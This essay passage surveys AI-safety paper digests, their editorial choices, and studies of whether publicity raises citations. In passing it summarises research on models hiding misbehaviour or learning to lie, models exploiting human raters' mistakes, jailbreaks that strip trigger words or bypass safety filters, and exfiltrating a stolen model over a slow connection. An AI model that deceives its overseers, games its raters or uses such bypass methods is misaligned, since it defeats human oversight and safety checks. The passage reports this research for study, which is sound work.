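Recent issues no longer use the four headings. Each paper now has a one-sentence summary, an explanation of several paragraphs, and a closing comment headed "Why This Matters", much like the label in Import AI. Issue 19 begins with *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which describes an experiment at OpenAI. In a quarter of the training, GPT-5 did a task and then reported whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned a reward if the report was accurate, even when it had broken the policy. GPT-5 became much more likely to admit misbehaviour.

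The newsletter then warns that if developers used the confessions to train away bad behaviour, they could end up with either an honest, harmless model or a malicious one that had learned to lie. OpenAI's researchers therefore kept confession training separate from the training that improved the model's abilities. The item explains more than any in the first issue and openly discusses malicious AI systems.

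Issue 19 came out on 12 March 2026. Up to then, the newsletter had averaged about one issue every three months, with some long gaps. Issue 10 appeared in September 2023 and issue 14 not until 2025, but issues 17 to 19 came out within four months. Issue 19 still appears to be the latest almost nine months later, although *CAIS Publications* lists the newsletter among CAIS's current titles.

According to the Center for AI Safety's archive, the AI Safety Newsletter reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026, averaging a little more than two weeks between issues. The ML Safety Newsletter has added only ten issues since CAIS launched the AI Safety Newsletter. CAIS has not explained the difference. Part of the reason may be that summarising technical papers is slow work, since Shah spent fifteen hours on each issue of his newsletter, but the difference also suggests that CAIS came to put the general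 public ahead of the researchers Hendrycks first wrote for.

### CAIS papers in a CAIS newsletter

CAIS also produces research, so it can use the newsletter to promote its own papers. Issue 9 has full entries on seven papers, two of which are on the list of CAIS's own research in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). One is the paper on natural selection, and the other is MACHIAVELLI, a test of deception and power-seeking in AI agents. Issue 18, the ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, covers three papers and credits none to CAIS. Issue 19 covers four and credits one to CAIS, working with Georgia Tech and Penn. Across the three issues, three of the 14 papers are from CAIS. The counts for Issues 18 and 19 rely on the institutions the newsletter names, so they could miss an author's second affiliation.

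Including other issues could raise or lower CAIS's share. Issue 16, *Prophet Arena*, credits none of its featured work to CAIS, while at least two of the seven topics in issue 10 are CAIS projects. According to Reletter's listing, issue 17 opened by reporting that leading models score 57% on tests of general intelligence and can do 2.5% of remote freelance work. The first figure comes from a paper that Hendrycks led, and the second from a benchmark that CAIS built with Scale AI.

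Counting papers also misses some of the material related to CAIS. Issue 9 reported a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the US National Science Foundation, which CAIS later said it had helped to initiate. Issue 16 described two projects that removed dangerous material from training data, and both measured their success with WMDP, CAIS's test of hazardous knowledge. The recent issues close with links to CAIS's other work, and issue 19 also advertises a CAIS fellowship.

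This doesn't prove that CAIS chose weak papers because they were its own. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning selected MACHIAVELLI for an oral presentation in 2023, so an independent editor might well have featured it. The choice of the natural selection paper is harder to defend, because CAIS called it conceptual and wrote in the same issue that the newsletter normally covers empirical work.

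Disclosure has improved since then. Issue 9 has seven entries, none with author names, so a reader who didn't follow the links could not tell which two papers were CAIS's. Issue 19 names CAIS in the first sentence about its paper. The paper shows how a thief could compress a stolen model enough to smuggle it out over a slow connection, then restore most of its performance with a little extra training. But CAIS still judges its own work in the comment that follows. It writes that earlier analyses "significantly underestimate" how easily someone could steal a model this way, and it quotes no outside researcher.

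CAIS sometimes reports on its own campaigns in the AI Safety Newsletter. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, opened with Anthropic's stock market launch, under a headline about accusations of recklessness. The accusations came from a public statement led by CAIS, with more than 1,000 signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks disclose CAIS's role in the second paragraph but not in the headline.

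### How many people read it

CAIS has not published a subscriber figure for the ML Safety Newsletter. At the end of 2023 it reported a combined total of more than 7,500 subscribers for its two newsletters. A year later it reported more than 24,000 for the AI Safety Newsletter alone and said that number had tripled during 2024, which implies about 8,000 at the start of the year. The ML Safety Newsletter therefore probably accounted for a small part of the combined total, but the figures are too rough to estimate its share.

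On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, issues 17, 18 and 19 received 5, 14 and 6 points and three comments in total. Blair's own post about Google's Gemini 3, published the day after issue 17, received 178 points and 42 comments. These votes are weak evidence of what the newsletter's intended readers think of it, because Hendrycks started it for researchers who don't spend time on such forums.

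## Newer digests and the evidence on attention, 2022 to 2026

In September 2016, a month after Clark sent out the first Import AI, arXiv received 9,869 papers. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) published these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog explaining new limits on submissions. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers per calendar month, including any that are rejected, and have at most three active submissions at once.

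arXiv calls the limit a stopgap. In the past, the work of writing a paper kept numbers down, and volunteer moderators restrained the few people who sent in far more than everyone else. AI tools have removed much of that work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying other people's by days or weeks. Gault (2026), who quoted him on the news site 404 Media, also reported arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who slice one study into several papers.

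October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is too short to judge the policy. There are reasons to expect little from it, though. telescoper (2026), of the blog In the Dark, pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, so large teams can take turns. The limit also doesn't affect people who submit only one or two papers a month.

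These totals cover every subject on arXiv. 闻乐 (2026) reported on the Chinese technology site QbitAI that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which seems to be a mistake.) Machine learning has a separate category, and arXiv's *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025) listed 1,379 papers there in the five daily mailings up to 4 June 2025. That is about 197 a day, three times as many as Karpathy counted in six categories in March 2017, and the count predates much of the recent growth.

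At five minutes a decision, screening 1,379 papers a week would take Shah 115 hours, before he summarised any. He would have dismissed most from their titles, but an editor has limited time to read a growing number of titles. Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's limit because it lets volunteers' spare time determine how much science enters the record each month. Digests have always had a worse version of this problem, because an author can submit a third paper the next month, but an editor may never return to a paper he skipped.

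arXiv has also restricted one alternative to digests, the review article. A good one summarizes several years of work in a subfield, while a digest covers a week. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, because people were using language models to produce poor ones.

### Digests that people write

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student, began posting a roundup of alignment papers on LessWrong in September 2022, two months after Shah's last issue. To keep to a weekly schedule, he copied the abstracts instead of writing summaries, and added his own thoughts on some of the papers. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, published weekly ML Safety Updates that autumn.

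*AI Safety at the Frontier* is a blog whose author chooses a paper of the month and several other highlights, mostly experimental work on machine learning. For September 2024 the author chose a paper on training language models with human ratings. It found that models can learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, winning more approval without doing the task better, while the raters make more errors. Another highlight reported that methods for making a model "unlearn" something don't really remove the knowledge, since training on unrelated material can bring it back.

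The blog leaves out posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its author recommends it to people who mainly follow those forums and might miss research published elsewhere. Shah's readers had told him in 2021 that they used his newsletter to find such research, so the blog partly replaces it, though it comes out once a month.

### Ten papers out of 681

The Guardrail (2026), a website with a weekly email, collects new papers from arXiv every day and uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, for the initial review. The model checks whether each paper is relevant to AI safety, assigns it to one of ten categories, adds more specific tags and condenses the abstract into a sentence or two. Since January 2026 the email has presented ten papers a week, ranked by significance and novelty.

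In the week of 16 to 22 February it listed 10 of 681 papers, or about 1.5%. The 681 cannot be all of that week's machine learning papers, because arXiv's list for that category alone had been twice as long the previous June. Either the software searches only part of arXiv or the model had already removed papers it classed as irrelevant, so the ten were less than 1.5% of the new research.

The first paper, *Intent Laundering* by Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter, argues that the harmful requests in standard safety tests contain obvious trigger words, and that models react to these words more than to the intent. When Golchin and Wetter removed the words and kept the intent, models complied more than 90% of the time, according to the digest's summary. The second paper describes an automated way to get past a model's safety filters by learning only one bit of information from each attempt. The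 fourth tests whether models resist such attacks in 12 South Asian languages. Software that checks every new paper would find this one, which an editor who relies on English-speaking colleagues and Twitter could easily have missed.

The scores are harder to trust. Each of the first five papers has marks for significance, novelty and quality, and an overall score out of ten. The second to fifth papers all have marks of 9, 9 and 8, but two score 9.0 overall and the other two score 8.4, so the overall score must depend on something else that the email doesn't show.

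The comments also do little to distinguish the papers. Six of the ten explanations of why a paper matters include the word "critical". Three of the five summaries break off mid-sentence, one after "bypasses token-", an error that anyone who read the issue before it went out would probably have noticed.

Two of the ten papers seem to be mainly about capability. One presents a simulated web for training AI agents, and the other tests how well language models plan a route through linked pages of knowledge. The digest's argument for the first is that a simulation is safer to train in than the real web. As with some of the robustness papers in Hendrycks's first issue, it is hard to tell whether that makes it safety work.

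The email always contains ten papers, however many the software has looked at. The Guardrail reported between 664 and 1,352 papers a week from mid-January to the end of March, and 2,591 in one week of May. The list therefore included about one in 66 papers in the quietest of those weeks and one in 259 in the May week. Some of the papers that missed the list in May would presumably have made it in January.

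### Scores and opinions

Readers of Shah's newsletter couldn't see which papers he had passed over. The Guardrail partly solves this problem by letting visitors browse the papers that didn't make its top ten, but they still can't see those that the model wrongly judged irrelevant. The developer admits that the model makes such mistakes and also lets in papers that don't belong, but thinks it "catches most things". Researchers could check this by reading a random sample of the rejected papers.

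The model's preferences may also change from month to month, because the developer is still revising its instructions. Shah's outlook was steadier, so regular subscribers could learn what he tended to overrate. They could also argue with him in the comments, and his views gave them much more to argue with than a score of 8.4 does.

The biggest difference is that a summary of an abstract can only repeat what the authors say about their own work, while Shah's opinions usually gave readers an independent judgement. If the quality marks also come from abstracts, they partly measure how well the authors write abstracts, so they don't provide that judgement either. Current language models can read whole papers and comment on them at length, so a digest could use them for more than summarising and marking abstracts. Readers would then need evidence that the comments were right often enough to be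 worth reading.

The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers that Anthropic's model read and sorted. It is closer to Shah's searchable spreadsheet than to his weekly email. One commenter found the categories too broad and wanted "adversarial robustness" divided by type of attack. Poor sorting does less harm in a database than in a top-ten list, because readers can still find the paper by searching another way.

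For now, models seem best suited to the five-minute decision about whether a paper deserves a closer look. If a model narrowed thousands of papers to 50 plausible ones, an editor could spend the week reading those.

### Two accounts on Twitter

A place in a digest doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the paper. Researchers who study the effects of publicity usually count downloads or citations because they can't observe reading directly. *TweeNLP* (2021) describes a 2012 study which found that arXiv papers with many mentions on Twitter also had more downloads and citations in their first seven months. The researchers warned that this didn't show that the mentions had caused the downloads or citations.

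They had good reason to be careful, because people who recommend papers try to recommend good ones. If Shah was excellent at spotting papers that other researchers would cite, his highlights would have gathered more citations than other papers even if nobody had opened his emails. Researchers try to separate an editor's skill from the effect of publicity by matching each publicised paper with a very similar one that received no such publicity, then comparing the two.

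In *Position* (2024), first titled "Tweets to Citations", Weissburg, Arora and colleagues did this for machine learning. They looked for Twitter accounts that had a large audience, regularly shared new arXiv papers and didn't mainly promote their owners' work. They found only two, belonging to Aran Komatsuzaki and a person known as AK. The tweets ran from December 2018 to October 2023, and half of the papers in them had reached arXiv within the previous 24 hours.

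For each of these papers, they looked for another from the same year and the same conference or journal. The two also had to be in the same bands for number of authors and for how often other researchers had cited those authors' work. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose title and abstract were closest in meaning, as measured by a language model.

| | AK | Komatsuzaki |
|---|---|---|
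| Papers shared | 9,171 | 1,273 |
| Papers matched | 6,890 | 955 |
| Median citations of shared papers | 24 | 31 |
| Median citations of matched papers | 14 | 12 |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 2.6 |

According to the abstract, shared papers had two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates the difference for papers AK shared. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Matching on these traits doesn't account for quality, so Weissburg and colleagues also compared the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They had scores for both papers in 939 of 7,222 pairs, or 13%, and found no significant difference. They then corrected their estimate by subtracting the difference in review scores from the difference in citations. Before the correction, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than a matched one to have above-median citations. If shared papers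 had also been 4 points more likely to have above-median review scores, the corrected effect would be 15 points. The correction made the effects smaller, but they stayed above zero in every version of the test. They were also smaller for the most highly cited papers, which people might have read anyway.

The correction accounts only for advantages that are reflected in review scores. A famous laboratory, a striking demonstration or a downloadable model might attract both a tweet and citations without raising a paper's score. The study could not control for institutions because the data on them were too patchy. Some matches are also loose. One example pair in the study matches a paper on how language models memorise their training data with one on why it helps to train models on altered copies of the data. Interest in language models was growing quickly in those years, so the first paper may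 well have gathered more citations regardless of who tweeted it.

The difference between the two accounts also suggests that skill in choosing papers plays some part. AK shared more than five papers a day on average, and Komatsuzaki fewer than one. Komatsuzaki's ratio is larger, as one would expect if Komatsuzaki were picking papers that would do well. But followers may also pay more attention to someone who recommends less, and AK also tweeted 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers, which therefore had publicity from both accounts.

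A randomised trial avoids the problem, because chance decides which papers get the publicity. Weissburg and colleagues didn't run one, but they cite two from other fields that found no significant effect on citations. In one of these (Branch and colleagues, 2023), life scientists with large Twitter followings repeatedly took five articles from the same journal and month and tweeted one at random. People downloaded the tweeted articles between two and four times as often immediately afterwards. Three years later, those articles had slightly more citations than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

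That result supports the idea that publicity leads people to open a paper, but casts doubt on whether it leads them to cite it. Machine learning could be different because its researchers use Twitter more and publish faster, and because the two accounts have far more followers than those in most earlier studies. Publicity probably raises citations in machine learning somewhat, but part of the gap in the table likely comes from the accounts' choice of papers.

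If it does, a few people's preferences affect whose work the field notices. From 2018 to 2021, both accounts shared mostly papers from American institutions, while China's share of the AI papers on such servers was rising. Weissburg and colleagues don't accuse either account of bias, and they lacked affiliation data for many authors.

### From tweets to newsletters

None of these studies measured a newsletter, and their results might not carry over to one for several reasons, including audience size. By 2021, about 98 people followed a link in a typical issue of the Alignment Newsletter, and they divided their clicks among all the papers in it. The papers AK shared had a median of ten more citations than their matches. Shah could have had that effect through clicks alone only if a large share of the people who opened a paper went on to cite it in one of their own.

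Shah's readers could also learn about a paper without opening it. A tweet usually gives little more than a title, an abstract and a link, whereas Shah's longer summaries often explained the main idea. A researcher might remember the summary a year later and cite the paper, so a newsletter could increase a paper's citations while reducing the number of people who read it. Citations would not measure most of Import AI's effect, because the officials and journalists Clark hopes to reach seldom write research papers.

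A tweet on the day a paper comes out can reach researchers while they are choosing their next project. A newsletter published every few months, as the ML Safety Newsletter has been, will often reach them after they have chosen.

Newsletters are also harder to study by matching. An account that shares five papers a day leaves out many that are nearly as good, so suitable matches are easy to find. An editor who picks four papers in three months has presumably looked for ones that stand out, and a matched paper would lack whatever makes them stand out.

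An editor could avoid this by running a small trial. Most editors have more good candidates than space. They could include the clear favourites as usual, toss a coin for each borderline paper, and a year or two later compare the downloads and citations of the borderline papers they included with those of the ones they left out. Each issue would have only a few borderline papers, so the trial would need to run for a long time, or several newsletters would have to combine their results.
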